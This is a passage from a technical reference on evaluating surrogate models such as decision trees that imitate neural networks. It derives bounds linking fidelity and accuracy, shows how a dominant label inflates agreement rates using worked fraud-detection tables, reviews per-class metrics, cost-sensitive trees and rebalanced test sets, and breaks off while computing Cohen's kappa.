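The five shares add up to 1. Writing A_N for the network's accuracy and A_S for the surrogate's,

A_N = p + q, A_S = p + r, F = p + v, and 1 − F = q + r + w.

The gap between the accuracies is A_N − A_S = q − r. Whichever model is more accurate, the size of this gap can't exceed q + r, which in turn can't exceed 1 − F. Therefore

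F ≤ 1 − |A_N − A_S|.

For the lower limit, the sum of the accuracies is 2p + q + r. Since p + q + r is at most 1, this sum is at most p + 1, so p is at least A_N + A_S − 1. The models agree whenever both are right, so F is at least p, and

F ≥ A_N + A_S − 1.

In the enzyme study at the start of this reference, the network was 76.4 percent accurate and the tree 71.8 percent. If both figures come from the same test inputs, the agreement rate must be between 48.2 and 95.4 percent. That range is too wide to be of much use, but it is narrower when both models are very accurate. The network and rules in the previous section were 96.3 and 94 percent accurate, so their agreement rate must be between 90.3 and 97.7 percent, again assuming the same inputs. Similar accuracies therefore guarantee high fidelity only if they are also high. Two models that are each 70 percent accurate might agree on as few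 as 40 percent of inputs.

This also qualifies Bewley's remark that a surrogate can do very well on either fidelity or accuracy and very badly on the other. In classification, that can happen only if the network is often wrong. If a network and its surrogate are both 95 percent accurate, they agree on at least 90 percent of inputs.

When the surrogate is the more accurate model, the upper limit is equivalent to F + A_S ≤ 1 + A_N. This inequality holds for any surrogate, because a surrogate cannot both match the network's prediction and be correct on an example the network gets wrong. It expresses Zhou's dilemma for a whole test set.

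### How many of the network's errors the surrogate repeats

With only two labels, two models that are both wrong must give the same label, so w = 0. The sum of the accuracies, 2p + q + r, is then equal to 2p + 1 − F, which gives

P(both right) = p = (F + A_N + A_S − 1)/2.

The share of inputs on which the network and the surrogate are both wrong is v = F − p. Dividing v by the network's error rate, 1 − A_N, gives the share of the network's errors that the surrogate repeats. For the ten loan applications, p = (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and v = 0.2. The network's error rate is also 0.2, so the tree repeats all of the network's errors, as shown in the table of applicants.

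This lets us estimate from published averages how many of the network's errors the TREPAN trees repeated, which Craven and Shavlik did not report. On heart disease, the network was 84.5 percent accurate, the tree was 81.8 percent accurate, and they agreed on 94.1 percent of held-out cases. Both were therefore right on 80.2 percent of cases and both wrong on 13.9 percent. The network was wrong on 15.5 percent, so the tree repeated about 90 percent of its errors.

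On promoters, the network's accuracy was 90.6 percent, the tree's accuracy was 87.6 percent, and the tree's fidelity to the network was 85.7 percent. Both models were right on about 82 percent of cases and both were wrong on 3.75 percent. The network was wrong on 9.4 percent, so the tree repeated only about 40 percent of its errors. A biologist using this tree to find where the network goes wrong would miss most of the network's mistakes.

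The same calculation works for the other two tasks with two labels and for the later experiments in Craven's thesis:

| Task | Version | Agreement rate | Agreement where the network is right | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | paper | 94.1 | 95 | 90 |
| Heart disease | thesis | 96.0 | 97 | 91 |
| Voting | paper | 95.9 | 97 | 83 |
| Voting | thesis | 96.8 | 98 | 85 |
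| Protein coding | paper | 92.4 | 95 | 58 |
| Protein coding | thesis | 94.1 | 96 | 58 |
| Promoters | paper | 85.7 | 90 | 40 |
| Promoters | thesis | 89.1 | 92 | 59 |

The last two columns are calculated percentages. The trees' agreement with their networks varies much less on cases the network gets right than on cases it gets wrong. The overall agreement rate mostly reflects the cases the network gets right, because there are many more of them. In the thesis, the protein tree and the heart tree differ by about two percentage points in overall agreement, but the heart tree repeats 91 percent of its network's errors and the protein tree repeats 58 percent.

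The smaller datasets make some of these figures imprecise. Only about 44 of the 468 promoter cases are network errors, so the rise from 40 to 59 percent amounts to about eight cases.

The trees repeated more errors on the tasks with smaller networks. The average network had 267 adjustable parameters for heart disease, 673 for voting, 2,277 for promoters and 2,641 for protein coding. A small network may compute a simpler function, which a tree can copy more completely, including its mistakes. Four tasks are too few to confirm this, and the tasks differ in other ways.

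A tree that makes the same error as the network hasn't necessarily copied it, because some cases are so misleading that a tree trained only on the true labels would also get them wrong. Error consistency, covered below with the alternatives to kappa, corrects for the shared errors expected from the two models' accuracies alone.

The formula for p does not apply to the telephone task, which has three labels, because the ensemble of networks and the tree can both be wrong but give different labels. The published figures therefore only determine a range for how often the tree repeated the ensemble's errors. The ensemble was 65.3 percent accurate, the tree was 63.3 percent accurate, and they agreed on 89.3 percent of cases. Let q be the share of cases where only the ensemble was right, r the share where only the tree was right, and w the share where both were wrong but gave different labels.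 Then q = r + 0.02 and q + r + w = 0.107, so 2r + w = 0.087. If w is zero, r is 4.35 percent, and the tree repeated the ensemble's error in 30.35 percent of all cases. If r is zero, it repeated the error in 26 percent. Since the ensemble was wrong on 34.7 percent of cases, the tree gave the same wrong label for between 75 and 87 percent of the ensemble's errors.

Anyone who has the true labels and both models' labels can directly calculate the share of the network's test errors on which the surrogate gives the same wrong label.

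### Users who want both

Many people who build surrogates want both fidelity and accuracy. Craven and Shavlik judged their trees by both, along with comprehensibility, and Craven credits the trees' fidelity for their accuracy. The networks were more accurate than trees grown directly from the data, and the trees that copied them faithfully often kept much of that advantage. Zhou could accept this and still maintain that someone who wants an accurate tree should choose it by its accuracy, no matter how much the network's labels helped in growing it.

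A stronger reply is that the dilemma affects only some of the disagreements. On heart disease, the tree and the network disagreed on 5.9 percent of cases. The network was right on 4.3 percent and the tree on 1.6 percent. Correcting the tree on the 4.3 percent would improve both fidelity and accuracy. Only on the other 1.6 percent would matching the network lower accuracy. On promoters, a better tree could remove about 8.7 of the 14.3 percentage points of disagreement while improving both measures.

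Craven's later trees support this. Fidelity and accuracy both rose on heart disease, voting and protein coding. On promoters, fidelity rose by 3.4 points while accuracy fell by 0.2. The share of promoter cases on which both the tree and the network were right rose by 1.6 points, and the share on which both were wrong rose by 1.8, so more than half of the gain in fidelity came from repeating more of the network's errors. Zhou's dilemma is therefore real, but a surrogate that is still a poor copy can often improve on both measures for some time before the dilemma matters.

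Zhou's division by purpose also has exceptions. Suppose a regulator has approved the lender's network, and the lender wants to replace it with a tree without changing anyone's decision. The lender should choose the tree by fidelity, even though it is a replacement.

Other users want to learn about the world as well as the network. A doctor who wants to know what a network has learned about heart disease needs both a network that predicts well and a surrogate that reproduces it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) argues that even a model that predicts the right outcomes, together with an explanation that matches it, doesn't show that the model works the way the phenomenon does. The two can suggest hypotheses, which then need support from outside evidence.

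Later work on rule extraction has largely kept Zhou's distinction. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes two tasks, one measured by fidelity and the other by accuracy on new data, and places earlier work on tree ensembles under the second. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) reports mostly fidelity because its goal is to imitate an opaque model, but notes that the same analyses would work with accuracy.

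Zhou's advice is usually sound for choosing between finished surrogates, but Zhou goes too far in calling accuracy useless for explanation. The accuracies of both tree and network were needed to calculate, from the published figures, that the heart tree repeats most of its network's errors and the promoter tree fewer than half. It makes sense to report both fidelity and accuracy, even when only one is used to select the surrogate.

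### When the surrogate misses what made the network better

People usually accept an opaque network because it predicts better than a simple model. A surrogate can match the network closely and still lose this advantage, as Eshbaugh (2025) showed in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* for networks that predict numbers instead of labels.

For each of four datasets, Eshbaugh trained a small neural network and fitted two linear models, one to the data (the baseline) and one to the network's predictions (the surrogate). A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Three datasets contained real data on medical insurance costs, concrete strength and California house values. The fourth was artificial, with outputs following the curve x·sin(x) plus noise. Eshbaugh used R-squared for every measurement and called the R-squared between surrogate and network the "linearity score".

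| Dataset | Baseline vs. truth | Network vs. truth | Surrogate vs. truth | Surrogate vs. network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | 0.784 | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.919 |
| Concrete | 0.594 | 0.859 | 0.582 | 0.666 |
| California housing | 0.576 | 0.791 | 0.566 | 0.697 |
| Artificial curve | −0.008 | 0.976 | −0.014 | −0.011 |

On medical costs, the surrogate accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the network's predictions but predicted actual costs no better than the baseline, so the network's whole advantage was in the remaining 8 percent. Eshbaugh's discussion of this dataset gives the surrogate's score against actual costs as 0.67, but this appears to be a mistake, since 0.6659 is the linearity score for concrete. The score in the tables is 0.78, both for a single run and as an average over five.

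*Faithful to What?*, the 2026 version, emphasises in its abstract that several surrogates did worse than the baseline, but the differences in the table above are at most about 0.01. The surrogates' failure to do better was also largely inevitable, because the baseline is already the best linear fit to the training data. A linear surrogate can't beat it on that data and is unlikely to beat it by much on similar new data. If the network's errors show no linear pattern, the two linear models should be nearly identical, as they are here. The experiments therefore show what a linear surrogate leaves out more than they show a general weakness of surrogates. A tree could have reproduced some of the curved relationships that the networks learned.

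For classifiers, the upper limit on F implies that a surrogate's accuracy is at least A_N − (1 − F). Comparing this minimum with the accuracy of C4.5, which learned directly from the data, shows whether the surrogate must keep some of the network's advantage. On heart disease, the minimum is 84.5 − 5.9 = 78.6 percent, well above C4.5's 71.0 percent. On promoters, the minimum is only 76.3 percent, below C4.5's 84.4 percent. The promoter tree did beat C4.5, but its agreement rate alone could not have shown this.

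In a further experiment in *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2026) trained the California models only on the middle 80 percent of the income distribution and also tested them on the poorest and richest tenths. Eshbaugh presented the work in April 2026 at a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The prediction errors below are root mean squared errors, in units of 100,000 dollars.

| Test data | Surrogate vs. network (R-squared) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
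|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80 percent | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Poorest 10 percent | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Richest 10 percent | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate fitted the network about equally well in the middle and at the top, but it was less accurate than the network in the middle and more accurate at the top. High fidelity limits how far apart two models' errors can be, but it doesn't determine which model is better. The surrogate would be better than the network for predicting house values in rich areas. For someone trying to understand the network, though, the surrogate's smaller error is a problem, because it hides part of the network's failure on an unfamiliar kind of input.

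### Why some researchers don't want perfect fidelity

Zhou assumes the network is fixed, but in tree regularisation, researchers change it during training so that a small tree can copy it more easily. At regular intervals, they fit a tree to the network's current predictions and measure the average number of tests an input passes through. Training then penalises the network for long paths as well as for wrong predictions. Because path length doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, researchers train a small additional network to estimate it.

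Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, used a separate tree for each of several groups of inputs, such as intensive-care patients with similar severity of illness. Agreement between networks and trees ranged from 87.6 to 91.0 percent across six datasets. They call perfect fidelity "actually undesirable" because the network should be able to predict differently from the tree on difficult cases. They could bring fidelity close to 100 percent by strengthening the regularization penalty, but this made the network less accurate.

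A network can be more accurate than its tree only if the two sometimes disagree, and the difference in accuracy is at most 1 − F. At 89 percent agreement, the network can be up to 11 points more accurate. At 100 percent, the two are equally accurate, and there would be little reason to use the network instead of the tree.

*Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) treats high fidelity more straightforwardly as a success. Its preferred training method reached a fidelity of at least 0.90 in all but one case, and it argues that this allows reliable conclusions about the network to be drawn from the tree. The two positions are compatible. A less faithful tree can be worth accepting for a better network while the network is still being trained, but once the network is fixed, every disagreement is a case that the tree explains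 wrongly.

In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, a sepsis specialist examined trees extracted from a network that predicts several patient outcomes. The tree for the need for mechanical ventilation made sense to him because it tested measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. This led to hypotheses about how missing variables had affected the network's training. But the reported agreement rate for hospital deaths was only 81.4 percent, the lowest of the twelve tasks and outcomes in the paper. Before looking for an explanation in the training data, it would be worth checking whether the network makes the same strange predictions for those young patients.

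## How a dominant label inflates the agreement rate

The sepsis specialist's tree for hospital deaths matched its network on 81.4 percent of cases. Whether that is a close match depends on how often the network predicts death. If the network predicts survival for 80 percent of patients, a surrogate that predicts survival for everyone would match it on 80 percent of cases. The agreement rate is hard to interpret whenever the network has a dominant label, a label it gives to a large majority of the test inputs.

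### The agreement rate as a weighted average

Suppose a bank's network labels card transactions "fraud" or "legitimate", and the bank builds a small decision tree to reproduce it. Running both on 10,000 test transactions gives this (invented) agreement table:

| | Surrogate: fraud | Surrogate: legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: fraud | a = 120 | b = 180 | 300 |
| Network: legitimate | c = 80 | d = 9,620 | 9,700 |
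| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The agreement rate is (120 + 9,620)/10,000 = 97.4 percent, but the tree flagged only 120 of the 300 transactions that the network flagged as fraud.

Per-class agreement, the agreement rate computed separately for each label the network gives, makes this visible. Each label's rate comes from one row of the table. It is 120/300 = 40 percent for "fraud" and 9,620/9,700 = 99.2 percent for "legitimate".

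The overall rate is a weighted average of these figures. Write s_k for the share of test inputs to which the network gives label k, and R_k for the per-class agreement on that label. Row k then contains n × s_k inputs, and the models agree on n × s_k × R_k of them. Adding up the rows and dividing by n gives

F = s_1 × R_1 + s_2 × R_2 + … + s_K × R_K.

For the bank, F is 0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.992 = 0.012 + 0.962 = 0.974. The fraud label has a weight of 3 percent, so the tree's handling of the network's fraud flags can change F by at most three percentage points. With the same performance on legitimate transactions, F would range from 96.2 percent if the tree reproduced none of the flags to 99.2 percent if it reproduced all of them.

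The identity also shows how little a published agreement rate guarantees about a rare label. In the worst case, every disagreement falls in the rare label's row, so

R_rare ≥ 1 − (1 − F)/s_rare.

With F = 0.974 and the rarer label given by the network to 3 percent of inputs, the minimum agreement on that label is 13.3 percent. The maximum is 100 percent, because all 260 disagreements could be on inputs to which the network gave the more common label. If the network gave the rarer label to 30 percent of inputs, the same F would guarantee 91.3 percent agreement on it. To guarantee 90 percent agreement on a label with a 3 percent share, F has to be at least 99.7 percent.

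### The constant surrogate as a baseline

The simplest check on an agreement rate is to compare it with the rate of a constant surrogate, which gives the dominant label to every input. Its agreement rate equals the dominant label's share, which is 97.0 percent for the bank. The tree's 97.4 percent is only 0.4 percentage points higher.

With two labels, the constant surrogate agrees with the network on c + d inputs and the tree agrees on a + d, so the tree's agreement rate is higher by (a − c)/n, here (120 − 80)/10,000. A surrogate therefore beats the constant surrogate only if the network also flags more than half of the inputs that the surrogate flags as fraud.

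That condition can exclude useful surrogates. Suppose a second tree reproduces all 300 of the network's fraud flags but also flags 320 transactions that the network labels legitimate. Its agreement rate is 96.8 percent, slightly worse than the constant surrogate's. This tree would still tell someone far more about what the network labels as fraud than the constant surrogate would, and probably more than the first tree would. A large lead over the baseline shows that the surrogate has captured something about when the network gives each label, but if the lead is small or absent, the agreement rate can't show whether it has.

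Few papers report this baseline, but some make it easy to work out. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, report the balance between the two labels alongside their fidelity figures. They mostly study local surrogates but also fitted one global linear model to a network that sorts artificial pictures of flowers into two classes. The linear model matched the network on 73.6 percent of pictures, and 47.4 percent of the pictures belonged to one class. A constant surrogate would have scored about 52.6 percent, 21 points less than the linear model. The 73.6 percent is a much better result than the bank's 97.4 percent when each is compared with what a constant surrogate achieves.

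Even when the label shares are unknown, a constant surrogate that always predicts the most common of K labels must agree with the network at least 1/K of the time. In the comparison by Kopanja and colleagues, RxREN, a method that prunes unimportant inputs from a network and derives rules from what remains, had an average fidelity of 0.331 on the credit data and 0.485 on the mushroom data. Both datasets have two labels, so a constant surrogate would have scored at least 0.5. On the page-blocks data, which has five labels, RxREN scored 0.111, while a constant surrogate would have scored at least 0.2. The comparison included six methods but no constant surrogate, which would have beaten RxREN on at least these three of the eight datasets.

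### Why the true label shares are the wrong ones

The weights in the identity are the shares of each label among the network's predictions, which can differ considerably from the shares among the true labels. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) published both sets of shares for four datasets in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. On each dataset, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, a simpler model that weighs and adds up the inputs. The table shows the percentage of test cases with the majority label.

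| Outcome to predict | True labels | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 78 | 81 | 80 |
| Passing the bar exam | 95 | 75 | 88 |
| Death in intensive care | 88 | 96 | 92 |
| Reoffending | 55 | 65 | 62 |

Suppose a surrogate matches the logistic regression for intensive care on 94 percent of patients. A constant surrogate, which always predicts the dominant label, matches it on 96 percent, so the first surrogate is two percentage points worse. It would seem six points better if the baseline were the 88 percent of patients whose true label is the dominant one.

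A model's predictions are often more skewed than the actual outcomes because of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a model predicts death only for patients whose estimated risk is above 50 percent. If many of the patients who die had an estimated risk of 20 or 30 percent, the model predicts survival for them, and death becomes rarer among the predictions than among the outcomes. Lowering the threshold would produce more predictions of death and a lower baseline without changing the model's weights. The label shares therefore have to be calculated at the same threshold as the agreement rate.

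The bar exam figures show the opposite pattern because of how Balagopalan and colleagues trained the models. Models trained on the original data predicted failure for less than 1 percent of students, so a surrogate that always predicted a pass would have agreed with them on more than 99 percent. To avoid this, they repeated the cases of failing students in the training data until both outcomes were equally common. In another experiment on the same data, they kept only features that carried no information about race and did not repeat any cases. Each model then predicted the same outcome for every student. Any surrogate fitted to such labels agrees with the network perfectly, but as Balagopalan and colleagues note, the resulting explanations are trivial.

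The surrogates were scored mainly by AUROC, the probability that a surrogate gives a higher score to a random input with one of the network's labels than to a random input with the other. A surrogate that gives every input the same score gets 50 percent, however common each label is. For the intensive-care network, a shallow decision tree had an AUROC of 73.4 percent, the lowest of the sixteen global surrogates. A surrogate that always predicted that network's more common label would have matched its labels on 92 percent of patients.

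### Balanced agreement, precision and F1

Balanced agreement is the unweighted mean of the per-class agreement rates, so each label counts equally however often the network predicts it. For the bank's first tree, balanced agreement is (40 + 99.2)/2 = 69.6 percent. With two labels, a constant surrogate always scores 50 percent because it matches the network on every input given one label and on none given the other.

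Per-class agreement on "fraud" measures how many of the network's flags the tree reproduces. Precision measures how many of the tree's own flags are also the network's: 120/200 = 60 percent. The F1-score combines the two as

F1 = 2a/(2a + b + c) = 240/(240 + 180 + 80) = 0.48.

In all three measures, the network's labels take the place of the true ones. Calculating them for the bank's surrogates gives:

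| Surrogate | Agreement rate | Agreement on "fraud" | Agreement on "legitimate" | Balanced agreement | Precision for "fraud" | F1 for "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | undefined | 0 |
| First tree | 97.4% | 40% | 99.2% | 69.6% | 60% | 0.48 |
| Second tree | 96.8% | 100% | 96.7% | 98.4% | 48% | 0.65 |

The second tree has the lowest agreement rate but by far the highest balanced agreement. However, balanced agreement makes the tree look better than many users would find it. The tree's 320 false flags are spread over 9,700 transactions, so they lower the agreement on "legitimate" by only 3.3 points. A fraud investigator who reads the tree's rules as a description of what the network flags would be wrong about half the time. Precision reflects this problem much more than balanced agreement does, so it makes sense to report both.

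F1 does not use cell d. If the bank added 90,000 routine transactions that both models label "legitimate", the first tree's agreement rate would rise to 99.7 percent, while its F1 for "fraud" would stay at 0.48. F1 resists this inflation only when the rarer label counts as positive. With "legitimate" as the positive label, the first tree's F1 is 0.99, and even the constant surrogate's is 0.98. Readers therefore need to know which label is positive to interpret an F1 of 0.99.

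Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, defined fidelity separately for each label, as the number of inputs to which both models give that label divided by the number to which the network gives it. Their method finds combinations of feature values that are typical of inputs with a certain network label, then selects a short list of combinations for each label, weighing that label's fidelity and coverage against the length of the list. Because it makes a separate selection for each label, good results on a common label can't compensate for a poor list for a rare one. Dembinsky and colleagues note that per-class figures can also use the true labels as the reference, but they then no longer measure fidelity.

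Moradi and Samwald's tables give one fidelity score per dataset instead of one per label, so they don't show fidelity on the rare labels. For the explanations that describe whole labels, the scores ranged from 0.829 to 0.887. On the income data the score was 0.851, while a competing method based on LIME, restricted to six features per label, scored 0.779. If these are plain agreement rates, and if the classifiers gave the majority label about as often as the ones Balagopalan and colleagues trained on the same census data, a surrogate that always gave that label would have scored around 0.80. Moradi and Samwald's method would then be about five points above this baseline, and the competing method slightly below it.

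### More than two labels

The weighted average works in the same way for any number of labels, but more of them can disappear from view. Suppose another of the bank's networks sorts transactions into "approve", "review" and "block":

| | Surrogate: approve | Surrogate: review | Surrogate: block | Total | Per-class agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network: approve | 8,910 | 80 | 10 | 9,000 | 99% |
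| Network: review | 235 | 560 | 5 | 800 | 70% |
| Network: block | 60 | 120 | 20 | 200 | 10% |

The agreement rate is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 94.9 percent, which is 4.9 points above the constant surrogate's 90 percent. Nearly all of that lead comes from "review". The surrogate reproduces only one in ten of the network's "block" predictions, and if it reproduced none, the agreement rate would fall by 0.2 points.

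Balanced agreement is 59.7 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for the constant surrogate (1/K in general). Macro-F1, the corresponding version of F1, is the unweighted mean of the labels' F1 scores, here (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.17)/3 = 0.62. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) uses macro-F1 to score predictions of true outcomes, so that frequent classes do not dominate the result.

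Unlike these summaries, the full table shows which wrong label the surrogate gives. Of the 180 blocked transactions it mislabels, it sends 120 to review and approves 60. A bank would probably be more concerned about the 60 approvals.

Balanced agreement also becomes unstable when there are many labels. The abalone data that Kopanja and colleagues used have 29. If a network gives one of those labels to only four test inputs, a single disagreement changes that label's agreement by 25 points and the balanced figure by almost one point. It might take hundreds of disagreements on a common label to change the balanced figure as much. If the network never gives a label, that label's agreement is 0/0 and has to be left out of the mean, so the report should state how many labels the mean includes.

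### Trees that ignore the rare label

A dominant label affects the surrogate as well as its score. An ordinary classification tree gives each end point the most frequent label among the inputs that reach it. Mairhöfer and colleagues describe this rule for CTree, one of the twelve methods they compare, which takes its labels from the forest it has to reproduce. Suppose 200 of the bank's transactions reach an end point, and the network flags 40 of them. That is 20 percent, almost seven times the overall rate, so the tests on the path capture a real pattern in the network's behaviour. The end point still gets the label "legitimate", because that causes 40 disagreements instead of 160. If someone then simplifies the tree by removing splits that don't raise agreement, they might remove the split that separated out these transactions.

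TREPAN's stopping rule can have an even stronger effect, because it can produce a tree without any tests. Suppose the user allows up to 5 percent of the network's labels at an end point to differ from the majority, and the network flags 3 percent of transactions. The first node would become an end point, and TREPAN would return the constant surrogate, with an agreement rate of 97 percent.

Cost-sensitive methods deal with this by making some disagreements count more than others. CORTEX, the method that Kopanja and colleagues propose, sets the cost of giving label j to an input with label i at

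C_ij = (N_i + N_j)/N_i,

where N_i is the number of inputs with label i. An end point gets the label with the lowest total cost. (The paper also describes i as the predicted label in one place, but its rule for labelling end points requires the order given here. With the order reversed, missing a rare label would be cheap.) For the bank, missing one of the network's fraud flags costs 10,000/300 = 33.3, and a false flag costs 10,000/9,700 = 1.03. An end point therefore becomes "fraud" as soon as the network flags more than 3 percent of the inputs there.

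With two labels, the total cost of a tree's disagreements is

b × n/N_fraud + c × n/N_legitimate = n × [(1 − R_fraud) + (1 − R_legitimate)].

The tree with the lowest total penalty for wrong labels is therefore the one with the highest balanced agreement on the inputs used to build it. With more labels, this is no longer exact, because the penalty also depends on which wrong label the tree gives.

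In *Enhancing Cost-Sensitive Tree-Based XAI Surrogate Method*, a follow-up presented in 2025, Kopanja, Savić and Longo tried costs based on how different the labels are. If a rare label resembles one common label more than another, confusing it with the similar one may be more acceptable, but the original formula assigns both errors the same cost when the two common labels are equally frequent. The new cost is the distance between the centres of the two groups of inputs, multiplied by the square root of N_j. The square root keeps the tree from favouring rare labels too strongly. One version uses the average of each group as its centre, and another uses the actual case that is closest on average to the rest of its group.

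With only two labels, the distance is the same in both directions and cancels out. That makes it easy to compare the formulas on the bank's data:

| Costs | Cost of a missed flag relative to a false flag | Share of network flags above which an end point becomes "fraud" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 50% |
| Distance-based | 5.7 | 15% |
| Original CORTEX | 32 | 3% |

Both cost-sensitive formulas would relabel as "fraud" the end point where the network flags 20 percent of transactions. If nothing else in the bank's first tree changes, its agreement on "fraud" rises from 40 to 53 percent and its balanced agreement from 69.6 to 75.4 percent. But the agreement rate falls from 97.4 to 96.2 percent, precision from 60 to 40 percent, and F1 from 0.48 to 0.46. The tree now flags 400 transactions, compared with the network's 300. Whether this makes it a better surrogate depends on whether the user is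 more concerned about missing the network's flags or about flags the network never raised.

Kopanja and colleagues tested CORTEX on eight public datasets. The table compares CORTEX with C4.5-PANE, an older method of extracting rules, on networks with two hidden layers. The results are averages over 100 runs.

| Dataset (labels) | Fidelity, CORTEX | Fidelity, C4.5-PANE | Rules, CORTEX | Rules, C4.5-PANE |
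|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (29) | 0.841 | 0.866 | 42 | 1,618 |
| Contraceptive (3) | 0.836 | 0.871 | 18 | 492 |
| Credit (2) | 0.875 | 0.862 | 12 | 205 |
| Mushroom (2) | 0.999 | 1.000 | 10 | 1,575 |
| Page blocks (5) | 0.979 | 0.980 | 18 | 694 |
| Wave form (3) | 0.888 | 0.794 | 53 | 1,434 |
| Wine (7) | 0.857 | 0.937 | 22 | 805 |
| Yeast (10) | 0.913 | 0.872 | 37 | 494 |

CORTEX came close to or exceeded the older method's fidelity on most datasets, with a small fraction of the rules. However, these are overall agreement rates, measured on the same inputs used to build the surrogates. The paper reports no per-class agreement, so we can't tell whether the higher misclassification penalties achieved their purpose of making CORTEX reproduce rare labels more often.

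Kopanja and colleagues also conclude that CORTEX can identify cases in which a network wrongly gives a common label to an input whose correct label is rare. That would be a fault in a surrogate meant to explain the network, since a faithful copy repeats the network's mistakes.

In the follow-up, the three versions of CORTEX mostly had the second-highest fidelity, behind an ordinary decision tree with weighted inputs, and no version was best on every dataset. The weighted tree is the easiest remedy to try, because scikit-learn, a standard Python library, can automatically weight each input in inverse proportion to the frequency of its label. Labelling the end points by weighted majority then maximises balanced agreement for any number of labels. The weighted tree's perfect fidelity in both studies was again measured on the inputs it had learned from.

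### Rebalanced test sets

Weighting or repeating cases in the training data changes the models. Balagopalan and colleagues repeated cases with the rarer label when training both the networks and the surrogates, to check whether label imbalance explained the differences in fidelity they had found between demographic groups. They found differences of a similar size. The check is fairly weak because its published results cover only the reoffending data, whose labels were nearly balanced to begin with, and the bar exam data, for which the main networks had already been trained on balanced labels.

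Rebalancing the test inputs changes what the agreement rate measures without changing either model. Suppose the bank tests its first tree on all 300 transactions that the network flags and a random 300 of the others. The expected agreement rate is then 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.992 = 69.6 percent, the same as balanced agreement on the full test set. This rate no longer estimates how often the tree will match the network on the bank's customers. The bank also doesn't need to discard 9,400 transactions to get this figure, because it can calculate it from the full agreement table, which gives a more precise estimate for "legitimate".

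Precision changes even more. The 300 legitimate transactions in the smaller set probably include only two or three of the tree's 80 false flags, so precision rises from 60 to about 98 percent. A reader would conclude that the network also flags nearly every transaction the tree flags, when in practice it flags only three in five of them.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) shows the same effect in real data on attacks against internet-connected devices. It scores a detector against the true labels rather than a network's predictions, but the arithmetic is the same. The natural test set was mostly attacks (about 95 percent, judging by the published rates), and a second test set had equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases.

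| Threshold | Test set | Attacks detected | False alarms among harmless cases | F1 for "attack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | natural | 82.9% | 30.8% | 0.898 |
| 0.50 | balanced | 83.0% | 30.8% | 0.776 |
| 0.11 | natural | 91.9% | 68.7% | 0.939 |
| 0.11 | balanced | 91.9% | 68.7% | 0.705 |

The per-class rates are nearly the same on both test sets, but F1 changes enough to reverse which threshold scores higher. The lower threshold has the better F1 on the natural set, even though it more than doubles the false alarms, but the worse F1 on the balanced set. Rebalancing the test inputs could likewise reverse which of two surrogates has the higher F1.

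Repeating rare cases in the test set also makes it larger without adding new evidence. If the bank included each flagged transaction 32 times, it would have 19,300 test inputs, but its estimate of agreement on "fraud" would still depend on only 300 different transactions.

The per-class rates stay the same only if the bank rebalances by the network's labels. If it instead keeps all transactions that later turned out to be fraudulent and an equal number of legitimate ones, it removes most of the network's false alarms along with the other legitimate transactions, and most of the remaining fraud flags are correct. The TREPAN trees matched their networks more often where the networks were right. If the bank's tree does too, its agreement on "fraud" will be higher in this test set than in practice. The bank can recover the ordinary agreement rate by computing agreement separately for truly fraudulent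 and legitimate transactions, then weighting the two results by how common each kind is among its customers' transactions.

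## Computing and reading Cohen's kappa for a surrogate and its network

The bank's first tree matched the fraud network on 97.4 percent of transactions, but a surrogate that had learned nothing about fraud could have come close to that. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, given how often each model assigns each label. Jacob Cohen proposed it in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960) for two people who sort the same cases into categories. *Beyond kappa* (1999) explains that early studies relied on the observed proportion of agreement, part of which would occur even if the raters had no systematic tendency to classify the same subjects alike.

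The textbook chapter *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an extreme example in which two observers agree on 68 percent of subjects although their ratings are statistically independent. This can happen if each observer answers "yes" for 80 percent of subjects, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

### The calculation with two labels

Write E for chance agreement, the agreement rate that two models would have if they kept their label shares but their labels were independent. Kappa is then

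κ = (F − E)/(1 − E).

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that it could be. With two labels, let s_N be the share of inputs that the network labels positive and s_S the share that the surrogate labels positive. Independent labels would both be positive on a share s_N × s_S of the inputs and both negative on (1 − s_N) × (1 − s_S), so

E = s_N × s_S + (1 − s_N) × (1 − s_S).

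Here is the agreement table for the bank's first tree again, with the counts expected under independence in brackets. Each expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by 10,000.

| | Surrogate: fraud | Surrogate: legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: fraud | 120 (6) | 180 (294) | 300 |
| Network: legitimate | 80 (194) | 9,620 (9,506) | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

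1. The agreement rate is F = (120 + 9,620)/10,000 = 0.974.
2. The network labels 0.03 of the transactions "fraud", and the tree labels 0.02 "fraud".
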